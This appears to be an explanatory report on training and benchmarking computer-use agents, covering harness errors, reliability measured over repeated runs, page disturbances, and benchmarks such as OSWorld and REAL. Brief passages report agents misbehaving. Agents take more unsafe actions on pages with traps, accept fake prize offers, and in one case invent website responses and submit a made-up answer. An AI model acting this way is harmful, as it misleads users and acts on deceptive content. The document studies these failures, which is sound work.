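Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of imitation by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on successful runs by GPT-5.5. Its success rate on browser tasks it had not practised rose from 14.8% to 60.0%. Those tasks ran on offline copies of 15 websites, so they didn't include the changes and bot checks of live sites. When the researchers removed GPT-5.5's reasoning from the examples, the trained model reached only 48.7%, so it apparently learned more from examples that explained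 each click.

Reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, comes later, as in MintAct's training. A model learns little from a task it always or never completes, so Gao and colleagues had their model try each desktop task eight times and favoured those it completed about half the time. During training they ran more than 200 virtual desktops at once.

Live websites are awkward for training agents because they can be slow, they change, and they sometimes block automated visitors. A practice request on a carrier's site would also reach a real salesperson. *OpenWebRL* (2026) nevertheless trained a small model directly on live sites and reports the best results among open-source agents on several difficult live tests. Other projects use copies of websites instead. Weblica replays recorded browsing sessions and adds new sites written by a coding agent. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent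 Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 rebuilt real sites from screenshots and gave each one a database, so a program could check whether the agent had changed the right record.

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automates this copying. Given a website's address, one AI agent explores the site, records what happens after each click and builds a working copy. A separate agent, which cannot edit the copy, compares it with the original and reports any errors back. By October the researchers had 244 copies of sites in 14 fields, and agents had completed 12,984 tasks on them. For the 84 sites with cost records, the model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and all other computing.

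The separate check caught errors that the building agent's own tests missed. Those tests passed in 219 of 229 reports, but the checking agent found well-supported errors in 39 of the 229. WebAnything's copies looked more like the original pages than copies that people had built with help from a coding agent, but they worked less well. Human judges compared both versions of 14 pages with the originals and judged WebAnything's closer for 12, with two ties. On five sites, WebAnything's copies passed 19 of 30 tests of buttons, forms and similar functions, while the human-assisted copies passed 23.

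The researchers then used the copies to produce training examples rather than for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 5,856 successful runs from 74 of the sites and tested it on three outside benchmarks. On REAL, a set of simulated websites, it completed 31 of 91 tasks, up from 22 before training. Fifteen of the 31 were tasks it had failed before, but it also failed six that it had previously solved. On Odysseys-Easy, a set of easier tasks from a benchmark of long web tasks, it fully completed four of 44, up from two.

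Improvement on the third benchmark, WebArena-Verified, was uneven. Overall success rose from 16.4% to 29.7%, and success on tasks that change something on a site rose from 10.5% to 42.0%. But success on tasks that retrieve information fell from 20.8% to 12.0%, partly because of a rule about the format of answers. Without that rule, the trained model would have scored 32.3% on retrieval, but the researchers didn't rescore the untrained model in the same way. On this evidence, training on copied sites made the model much better at tasks like filling in a quote form, but its effect on tasks like reading tender listings is unclear. The model is also small, so the results may not carry over to the far stronger models in commercial agents.

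### WebFovea and the missed clicks

Better training doesn't help if the harness puts the click in the wrong place. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) documents this problem in more detail than most. Han, an independent researcher, entered an agent in a contest based on WebRetriever, a benchmark on live websites, where it had to operate each site and return a single checkable answer. Han used Claude Opus 4.6 for all four entries and changed only the harness. The score on 100 hidden tasks rose from 31 to 57 out of 100, and the agent finished second.

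Han divides each step into four stages: parsing, execution, feedback and observation. The harness turns the model's reply into an action, carries it out on the page, reports the result to the model and shows it the next view. An error at any stage can look like bad reasoning. For example, the model may have chosen the right button even though its clicks keep landing on an empty part of the page.

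The parsing errors came from unexpected text in the model's replies. Sometimes the model wrote out the rest of the task in one reply, including invented website responses. In one case, the harness submitted the model's made-up answer at the first step. Han changed the harness to keep only the first action. In other cases, the model added markers of the kind used to separate conversation turns, and the harness typed them into search boxes. This happened in 15 of 305 task runs. When Han replayed 7,705 recorded steps, the correction changed all 551 affected steps and none of the others.

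The worst execution error was in the coordinates. The harness sent screenshots 1920 pixels wide, but the service that ran the model reduced them to about 1440 before passing them to the model. The harness didn't scale the model's coordinates back up to the full-size screen, so every click landed at about three-quarters of its intended distance from the left and top edges.

On a carrier's form, a "Get quote" button at (1600, 900) would appear to the model at (1200, 675). The harness would then click at (1200, 675) on the real screen, 400 pixels too far left and 225 too high. For a wide box at (200, 100), near the top left corner, the error would be only 50 and 25 pixels, so the click might still hit it. An agent with this fault could fill in the first boxes of a form correctly but seem confused further down.

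Han noticed that none of 1,312 clicks landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. A test image with six markers at known positions confirmed the cause. The solution was to shrink the screenshot before sending it and multiply the model's coordinates by the correct ratio. On a real page, this reduced the clicks' distance from three targets from 122 to 189 pixels to within five pixels.

Han ran the old and new versions on the same 24 tasks. The old version completed 8, and the new one completed those 8 and 12 more. If each change in result were equally likely to be an improvement or a setback, all twelve would be improvements only about once in 4,000 times, so the improvement is very probably real. The new version contained other changes too, but Han attributes most of the improvement to the coordinates, because misplaced clicks had kept tasks going until they reached the step limit.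 The share of tasks that hit the limit fell from 67% to 4%, which supports that explanation without proving it.

Anthropic had warned developers about this error in May. Its guide describes the mismatch between image and coordinates as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. Its newer tool rejects images that are too large instead of shrinking them without warning, so this fault should now be easier to notice. Developers still have to scale the coordinates back.

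Ordinary parts of web pages caused other execution errors. A native dropdown is a standard menu that the browser draws outside the page, so its list of options doesn't appear in a screenshot of the page. In one task the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. Han added an action that sets the option directly and allows for small differences in spelling, such as "Vietnam" and "Viet Nam". Many carriers' country menus could cause the same problem.

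Embedded frames, which display one web page inside another, sometimes did not respond to mouse clicks. In one test, three ordinary clicks had no effect, but a click sent through the page's code worked. Han changed the harness to try this second method whenever a click in a frame changed nothing. The harness then completed a task on an embedded data dashboard that no earlier version had solved.

In a simpler mistake, the contest's starting code prompted the model to submit a search by ending its text with a line break, but the harness never pressed Enter. Of 356 typing actions, 79 ended with a line break. Han fixed this and added an action that clears a box, types into it and reads back its contents. With both changes, the agent solved four of ten selected tasks instead of two. Without the Enter fix, a search on a tender portal would never run, and the agent might mistake the portal's default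 list for the search results.

Han's feedback stage compares the page before and after each action and tells the model if nothing changed. An early version checked only the main page, so it reported successful clicks inside embedded frames as having no effect, and the model abandoned an approach that was working. Even accurate feedback solved none of ten tasks where the agent kept repeating useless actions. The model acknowledged the messages in its reasoning and repeated the action anyway. Han then relied on limits in the harness, which refuses an action after a set number of uses.

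Han added an action that moves the pointer over a chart to reveal hidden values. With this action and the coordinate correction, the agent solved four of five tasks that needed such values. An action that read text from the page's code to verify an answer was less useful. The agent used it in five of six test tasks, but it didn't correct the answer in any of them.

### What WebFovea's scores can show

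The table lists the four entries with their main changes.

| Entry (2026) | Score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31 | Coordinate correction, dropdown and hover actions, ban on shortcuts |
| 31 August | 41 | Search for text on a page, back button, better sharing of tasks between workers |
| 1 September | 46 | Removal of stray markers, new typing action, Enter key |
| 2 September | 57 | Clicks inside embedded frames, limit of 80 steps, repeated attempts at failed model calls |

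The first entry already included the coordinate correction, so the rise from 31 to 57 measures the later changes. The paired test measures the version that introduced the correction. Han never entered the contest's original code with the same model, so the score of that code on the hidden tasks is unknown, but it solved none of ten local tasks.

Han attributes about seven points of the ten-point rise between the two entries to speed and about three to accuracy. The first entry completed only 79 tasks before time ran out and answered 31 of them correctly. At the same accuracy, the second entry would have scored about 38 on the 97 tasks it completed.

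Each score also comes from a single run on live websites. If each result is treated as a random sample of 100 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about seven points. A rise of 26 points is much larger than that, but the rise from 41 to 46 could easily be luck. Most tests of single changes used only one to ten tasks. Han built and evaluated every part alone. Some of the corrections, including the one for coordinates, are specific to one model and the service that ran it. The same changes might add much less to an agent with a different model or a better starting harness.

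The contest also bans shortcuts that a business might want. An early version of the agent could open any web address, and 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as querying a site's data directly or using a search engine. The organisers required agents to work through each site's own pages, so Han removed these shortcuts. A building firm would gladly let its agent open a portal's search results by direct link, so the agent could do better there than its contest score suggests.

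### How much the harness matters

Shao and colleagues looked for similar faults in other people's software, which provides a partial check on Han's account. They confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents, with 26% in observation, 31% in planning the next action, 24% in execution and 18% in feedback. One agent always gave its model a screen size of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size, which could cause the same kind of error that Han found. Another pressed the Escape key to close a window, and its own safety feature treated this as the user's command to stop.

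The faults are common, since 90% of the agents had at least two types, but the percentages don't measure how often agents fail in use. The researchers began with 99 confirmed faults from bug reports and then searched the other agents for the same mistakes. They studied only failures involving the tools around the model, so the results can't show how many failures come from the model's own judgment.

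Controlled comparisons of harnesses are easier to find in other kinds of agent work, and their results vary widely. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested several harnesses on questions for general AI assistants and found that, with the same Claude Opus model, the choice of harness changed accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own.

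Two other coding studies found much smaller effects on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three harnesses. Success rates with the same model differed by no more than eight points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. One model still needed twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

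Much of the difference may be because these studies mostly compare harnesses that already work, whereas Han began with one that misplaced nearly every click. Coding agents also exchange text with the computer, so they don't have to convert a position in a picture into a position on a screen. Once a screen agent's harness works, further changes may affect its costs more than its success rate.

If an agent fails on one carrier's form, paying for a stronger model may not help the exporter, because it won't correct a scaling error or make an invisible menu appear. Han's test image, which has markers at known positions, is a cheap way to check the clicks first. A screen recording with each click drawn on it can show whether the agent chose the wrong button or missed the right one.

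## Controlled experiments: repeated runs and altered pages

An agent can click accurately and still choose the wrong target. A long form gives it many chances to make a mistake, and an agent that fills in the form correctly once may fail on the next attempt. Researchers study these errors by running an agent on the same task several times, or by changing the page and comparing the results.

### How small errors add up

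If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a task of n steps is

P = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks. Filling in twelve carriers' forms, at an average of 26.5 steps each, takes 318 steps, and the same agent would finish them all without a mistake only 4% of the time. To do that 90% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

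Agents can also correct themselves, for example by noticing that the weight went into the wrong box and retyping it. If an agent notices and undoes a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

An agent that makes ten mistakes in every 1,000 steps but undoes 80% of them leaves two uncorrected. It completes 96% of 20-step tasks.

| Length of task | 99% of steps right, no correction | 99% of steps right, 80% of errors undone | 99.9% of steps right, no correction |
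|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 318 steps | 4% | 53% | 73% |

On short tasks, an agent that corrects most of its errors does nearly as well as one that makes a tenth as many. But an agent can't correct some errors, such as a quote request with the wrong weight that has already reached a salesperson.

Both formulas assume that all steps are equally hard and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. Suppose instead that 19 steps never fail and the twentieth, picking an address from a drop-down list, succeeds 80% of the time. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent completes 80% of tasks instead of 82%. The completion rate is nearly the same, but a better way of handling that one menu would prevent every failure.

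Mistakes that cause other mistakes have a larger effect. An agent that opens the form for parcels instead of pallets may fill in five boxes wrongly in a row. If all errors came in groups of five, an agent with the same 1% error rate would spoil only about 4% of 20-step tasks, not the 18% given by the simple formula.

Steps in real tasks depend on one another. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and many of these build on earlier ones. For example, an agent that never finds the right form cannot enter the weight. The formulas therefore help explain why length matters, but they can't predict a particular agent's success rate.

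*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Among the runs that had actually failed, poor planning and failure to check results were more common than misplaced clicks and other execution errors. This suggests that developers could improve agents a lot by getting them to notice their mistakes.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

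Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so an agent may take a different route through the same form each time. Testers have two ways to summarise the results of repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability q,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

pass^k = qᵏ

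Testers don't know q, so they run the task n times, count the successes c, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs. The ten runs contain C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these groups, so pass^3 is 35 ÷ 120, or 29%. All three failed in one group, so pass@3 is 119 ÷ 120, or 99%. The testers then average these figures over all their tasks.

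A high pass@k helps only if somebody can tell which attempt was right, and the exporter usually can't tell a right price from a plausible wrong one. On a write task, each extra attempt may also send the carrier another request. A building firm that relies on the same check every morning needs a high pass^k.

An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to its pass^k. An agent that has a 70% chance of success on every task will succeed three times in a row on about 34% of them (0.7³). An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but its pass^3 is 70%. Any other pattern with that average gives a figure between the two. The exporter's clerk can plan around the second agent's failures, which always fall on the same tasks, but not the first agent's.

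### The same tasks ten times over

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) measured which pattern real agents follow. The study used OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks on which Anthropic and OpenAI reported their early scores. After each run, a program checks whether the computer is in the right state.

In one experiment, researchers ran GPT-5 ten times on each task in their own harness, Agent S3. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% all ten times (pass^10). It solved the other 42% only in some runs, and it never solved about 22%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, at its average of about 58%, it would have solved almost every task at least once but only about 0.4% of them all ten times.

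The researchers ran each of three models three times in most of their other experiments. The table compares the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs with the share it would have solved in all three if its failures had been spread evenly across all tasks.

| Model | Average success | Three out of three, if failures fell evenly | Three out of three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
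| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

All three models came closer to failing on the same tasks every time than to failing at random. This is encouraging for the exporter, because if the agent completes a carrier's form three times in a row, it can probably handle that form. But Sonnet 4.6's three-out-of-three score was still nine points below its average, so a single trial would have been misleading on a good many tasks.

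The models have improved since then. Dong reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld. With that average, pass^3 could be anywhere between 58% and 83%, so we can't tell from it how much more consistent the newer model is.

Errors in the checking programs also affect these figures. Of the 150 supposed failures that Qian examined, 23 were not the agent's fault. The program rejected a correct result in 16 of them, and the task was broken in the other seven. If the same share of GPT-5's failures on OSWorld were not its fault, its true average would be about 64% instead of 58%. A program that always rejects a valid answer also makes a task look impossible for the agent, which would exaggerate how concentrated failures are in particular tasks.

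Agents that don't work through a screen are inconsistent too. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests agents on general research questions and simulated airline customer service, and finds a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Agents tend to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Narayanan (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Neither work covers screen agents, which also have to deal with slow pages and misplaced clicks.

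### Randomness, appearance and instructions

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tested whether the results varied because of randomness in the models' choice of words. They made three smaller open models always choose the likeliest word. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Making the agents follow one fixed plan in every run brought Qwen back to 21.9%, close to its original score, and gave the other two little or no further improvement.

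Even with the model's randomness turned off, each model's three-out-of-three score was well below its average. The two scores would have been equal if nothing had differed between runs, so something outside the model must have varied, perhaps how quickly a window opened. A carrier's website will vary at least as much as a test computer, so an exporter can't make an agent dependable just by turning off the randomness.

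The other experiments used the three stronger models. The table shows pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, under each condition.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
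| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The researchers made cosmetic changes to the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which affected what the agent had to do. Sonnet 4.6 still lost a net 20 tasks from those it had solved every time, more than chance would easily explain. GPT-5 lost ten, which could be luck, and Kimi K2.5's results hardly changed.

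The design probably understates the effect. Each altered set combined one ordinary run with two altered ones, so a third of its runs used the unchanged desktop. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the results can't show whether the cursor or the icons hurt performance. A new wallpaper is also a much smaller change than a carrier's redesigned form.

Rewriting the instructions made a bigger difference. Some of the originals were ambiguous. When GPT-5 was told to make Times New Roman the default font, it changed the open document, but the program that graded the task checked the settings for all new documents. The researchers had a model rewrite each instruction to state what the program would check, then corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand because they made the task impossible or too easy. All three models improved, although Kimi K2.5's clearest gain was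 in how often it succeeded rather than in how many tasks it solved every time.

Part of this gain came from repairing the test. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the program accepted only a list of exactly three. The new instruction asked for three, and the agents went from no successes to three out of three. An ordinary user couldn't have known to ask for that. Other rewrites are closer to what a careful user could do. In a task about adding a researcher to a spreadsheet, the new instruction named the six columns to fill in and explained which publication to use, and success rose from 0% to 100%. The exporter could similarly ask for the price in pounds, including the fuel surcharge but not VAT, instead of just "the price".

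Retries helped most when the agent was told what it had done wrong. But that feedback came from a model that played the user and had access to the checking program's requirements. To give the same feedback, a clerk would have to check each result closely, which would use up most of the time saved. For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, one attempt with a clear instruction did slightly better than several retries without feedback, and it costs less.

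The researchers also tested whether agents could learn from earlier runs, as they might from saved scripts and notes that could make repeated work cheaper. A model compared each agent's successful and failed runs and wrote a plan for the next attempts. Starting from the clearer instructions, two rounds of this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi K2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then recovered to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Sonnet often solved tasks with code, whose effects the reviewing model couldn't see on the screen. The reviewing model also had reliable information about which runs had succeeded. Without it, an agent on a carrier's site could follow a plan based on a run that only looked successful and repeat the same mistake every day.

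### A button with the wrong name

Repeating a run reveals only errors that come and go. Zecchini describes an experiment in which his team at Merj built a page with two buttons and gave them misleading ARIA labels. These labels are names in a page's code that screen readers announce but most visitors never see, and they also supply the names in the accessibility tree. When the team asked one agent to save a document, it made the same error in all 25 runs, clicking Cancel first.

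The agent chose Cancel first in all 25 runs, so its true rate of doing so is very unlikely to be below about 89%. Running it three times and taking the majority choice would have picked the wrong button every time. An agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't have seen the hidden labels, so comparing two agents with different inputs would be a better check than repeating one agent. The 89% figure covers only the first click, and an agent could still recover if Cancel did nothing permanent.

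The experiment isolates one cause well, because the team chose the labels and nothing else had to change between a good page and a bad one. It can't show how often labels on real sites contradict the visible text. Missing labels are probably more common than reversed ones. The test is one of 100 that Merj built for the purpose. Zecchini warns that the results apply to particular versions, since a scenario that failed in December might pass some months later. He concludes from the wider research that a large share of browser agents' failures comes from faults that accessibility specialists already know how to correct, such as bad names and unclear feedback. A carrier that corrected these faults for blind customers would also help agents.

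### Pop-ups, delays and small print

In September, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested 42 of the many other ways real pages can disrupt an agent. They saved copies of pages from sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC, inserted disturbances into the code, and compared how agents did on the clean and altered versions. They did the same with several Android apps. The benchmark has 207 tasks, 172 on web pages and 35 on phones. Seven agents each attempted the tasks for their platform three times in each version. One agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six used GPT-5.5.

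Every agent did worse on the altered pages. The five web agents' pass@3 scores fell by 13.8% to 42.9% relative to their clean scores. The best of them, Self-Operating Computer, dropped from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the worst, WebVoyager, from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents both scored 40.0% on clean apps, but one fell to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%, a relative fall of 78.6%. Clean scores therefore didn't show which agents would cope with disturbances.

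Wu and colleagues sorted the disturbances into four kinds.

| What the disturbance affects | Examples | Relative fall in pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Meaning | Misleading or contradictory text | 26.7% |
| Response to actions | Controls that react in unexpected ways | 23.1% |
| Appearance | Cookie banners, tiny or pale text | 16.0% |

Changes in timing did the most harm, and changes in appearance, the usual worry about a redesign, did the least. This fits how agents work, because they decide from a screenshot that may be out of date. If a carrier's price takes five seconds to load, the agent may read an empty box or last week's price from a saved draft. A harness can prevent some of these errors by waiting until the page stops changing.

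Disturbances also changed the steps agents took, even when they completed both versions of a task. In those cases, matching an agent's steps on the altered page to its steps on the clean page took edits equal to, on average, 81% of the clean run's length. This makes it harder to supervise an agent by comparing its actions with an earlier successful run. Agents also took more unsafe actions, and the share of Claude's runs with no unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. This result partly reflects pages meant to deceive, because some of the disturbances were traps, such as fake search bars.

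On clean pages, GPT-5.5 achieved the best score, 85.6%, with one harness and 31.3% with another, WebVoyager. That gap is far larger than the eight points that separated harnesses in one study of coding agents. Some of it may come from the limit of ten steps per run. Each harness cycle counted as one step, so a harness that packs several actions into each cycle could get more done before the limit.

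Under pass@3, an agent gets full credit for one success in three runs, which can hide much of the damage from a disturbance. Suppose a disturbance cuts an agent's chance of success per run from 50% to 40%, a relative fall of 20%. Its pass@3 score falls only from 87.5% to 78.4%, a relative fall of about 10%. An exporter who runs each form once would see the full 20% fall.

GPT-5.5 also judged whether each run had succeeded. It agreed with human judges 94% of the time on a sample, which is good enough for measuring large differences but less so for small ones. The results for individual disturbances are much weaker evidence than the averages, because each was tested on so few tasks. Some disturbances, such as blurred grey pages, had almost no effect, while placing a page inside an embedded frame cut success to zero. The embedded-frame result is still plausible, because Han had trouble with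 clicks inside such frames.

Saved pages allow a fair comparison because the clean and altered versions differ only in the disturbance. But they lack anything that depends on the site's server, such as a price calculated for a particular pallet. Ten steps are also too few for many quote forms, so the experiment provides little evidence about disturbances that add up over a long task.

### When the connection fails

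A page may also fail to load. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the agent and the website that could delay traffic or replace a page with an error message, so they could use existing benchmarks without changing the agents or the sites. The main runs used GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, with a different agent for each benchmark. They covered 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL and 643 from WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites that shares its name with an agent.

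The researchers tested a network error, in which the page loads slowly and then shows a connection message, and a server error, in which the site reports an internal fault. A person would probably reload the page, so in some runs the researchers told the agent to do that.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
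| Network error, told to reload | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

Network errors eliminated 70% to 95% of successes. On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent typically declared the task impossible and stopped. Users can see this kind of failure, whereas an empty list of tenders can look like a valid result.

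The added instruction restored almost all the lost successes on WebVoyager and about 40% to 50% of them on WebArena, but it didn't help with network errors on REAL. The WebVoyager figure for server errors is doubtful, because the text gives a gain of only 0.25% while the table shows 11 points. Differences between the agents also explain some of the differences between columns. WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when it meets an error, which is probably why server errors hurt it least.

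Slow-loading scripts, which leave a page with missing images or buttons that don't work, had less consistent effects. They made no real difference on WebVoyager's live sites but hurt the agents' performance on the two sets of simulated sites. The simulated sites load fewer scripts, so delaying a handful disables more of the page. Harmless pop-ups with a close button rarely caused trouble, but all three models tested usually accepted a fake prize offer.

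A later version of the study, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026), used the same program to produce training examples in which an agent meets a fault and recovers. After training on them, Qwen3-8B recovered from errors 88.9% more often in relative terms. The skill can therefore be taught, though the increase could be from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

Wu's and Kara's teams both measured how much damage a disturbance does once it occurs, but not how often disturbances occur on ordinary websites. A user needs both numbers. If a share f of visits meets a disturbance that turns a share d of successes into failures, the agent loses f × d of its successes overall. Suppose a portal's connection fails on 1% of visits and the agent always gives up. A building firm that checks sixty portals every morning would then miss about three checks in a working week. If one visit in five meets a minor disturbance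 that turns 16% of successes into failures, the firm would lose nearly two checks a day, or more than nine a week. The connection failures would be the smaller problem, and also the easier one to fix, since the harness can reload a failed page without calling the model.

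## Tests on simulated websites and desktops

Many benchmarks use working copies of websites, or whole virtual desktops, that the testers control, rather than saved pages. On a copy of a carrier's site, an agent could fill in the quote form, submit it and get a price without bothering a salesperson.

Copies also make tests repeatable. Testers can reset a copy after every run, so each agent starts from the same pages and data. They can also read the records behind the pages, so a script can check whether the agent booked the right room. On a live site, usually only the owner can see those records.

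OSWorld, a desktop benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, sent agents to some live websites instead of copies. XLANG Lab found that Google's search page and several shopping sites began to block the test machines or show them CAPTCHAs, so the scores partly measured how sites treated bots.

### WebArena and REAL

WebArena, released in 2023, has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and GitLab. In one task, the agent has to plan the shortest drive around Pittsburgh's art museums and record the order in a GitLab project. A program checks whether the project contains the right list. For tasks that only ask a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. The best agent in the original study used GPT-4 and completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%.

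In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues argue that some WebArena tasks are ambiguous or unlike everyday web use, and that agents can exploit shortcuts that real sites don't offer. Their benchmark has 112 tasks on copies of 11 well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail, Uber and United Airlines.

One REAL task, set on a copy of Airbnb, is to book the last place the user stayed in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars, for 12 to 14 December, and send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier stay. A script scores tasks like this by comparing the site's stored data before and after the run, and every expected change must match exactly. A language model marks answers to questions against a list of requirements. When a task involves both an action and an answer, the agent must pass both checks. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, to test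 whether the agent reports that it couldn't finish.

In 2025, the best model in the researchers' basic harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of REAL's tasks. People completed 96%, with three minutes for each task. That model is several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence about current agents. The differences between sites may last longer, since the copies of United Airlines and Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, were consistently the hardest. Booking a flight resembles requesting a freight quote more than searching an inbox does.

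### OSWorld passes the human score

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks on virtual computers that involve office programs, a browser, an email program and other common software. In one task, the agent updates a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions from a folder of receipts. A script written for that task checks the finished spreadsheet and passes or fails it, with no partial credit.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, after several institutions pointed out about 300 problems. The table lists scores in the order the models appeared, starting with the original 2024 study.

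| Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the original study | 12.2% | Original |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps | Original |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | Verified |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | Verified |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Verified |

The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scores are OpenAI's figures, as reported by DevStyleR, and the last three come from a comparison that R&D World (2026) published in June. By the end of September, the highest score listed by Steel.dev, which tracks published results, was 86.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Progress has clearly slowed near the top. Some of the remaining failures may be due to flaws in the test, as were some of those Qian examined.

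GPT-5.4 was the first model in the table to pass the human score of about 72%, but that score is a weak measure of human ability. It came from computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before. They also attempted the original tasks, some of which were faulty. People would probably score higher on the corrected version, and an experienced bookkeeper would probably score higher still.

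The tasks are also short, with a median of about two minutes for a person, and agents take about 30 steps. A single carrier's quote form is about that long, so the OSWorld result is encouraging for the exporter. However, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that agents can do much of OSWorld with terminal commands and Python scripts. An agent can edit a spreadsheet with a script, but a carrier's price isn't in a file on the user's computer. Epoch AI is less worried that the test leaves out Windows and Microsoft Office, because some evidence suggests that skills carry over between systems.

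### Longer work in OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder successor to OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. The researchers host 31 websites themselves, including copies of email, banking and team-chat services, so that layouts don't change and automated visitors aren't blocked.

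In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned reimbursement portal. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and gets the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email may arrive while it works and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by a language model that knows only certain facts.

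Scripts, with some help from a language model, check the final result against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. Epoch AI describes two ways to score these checks. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task. An agent that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of 0%.

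With up to 500 steps per task, the best agent in the June study, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The researchers attribute few of these failures to clicking or coding. More often, agents forgot requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Qian's failed runs showed a similar pattern.

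GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs, and it did worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Success on a desktop may depend on shortcuts that websites without an API don't offer, which matters when choosing an agent for those sites.

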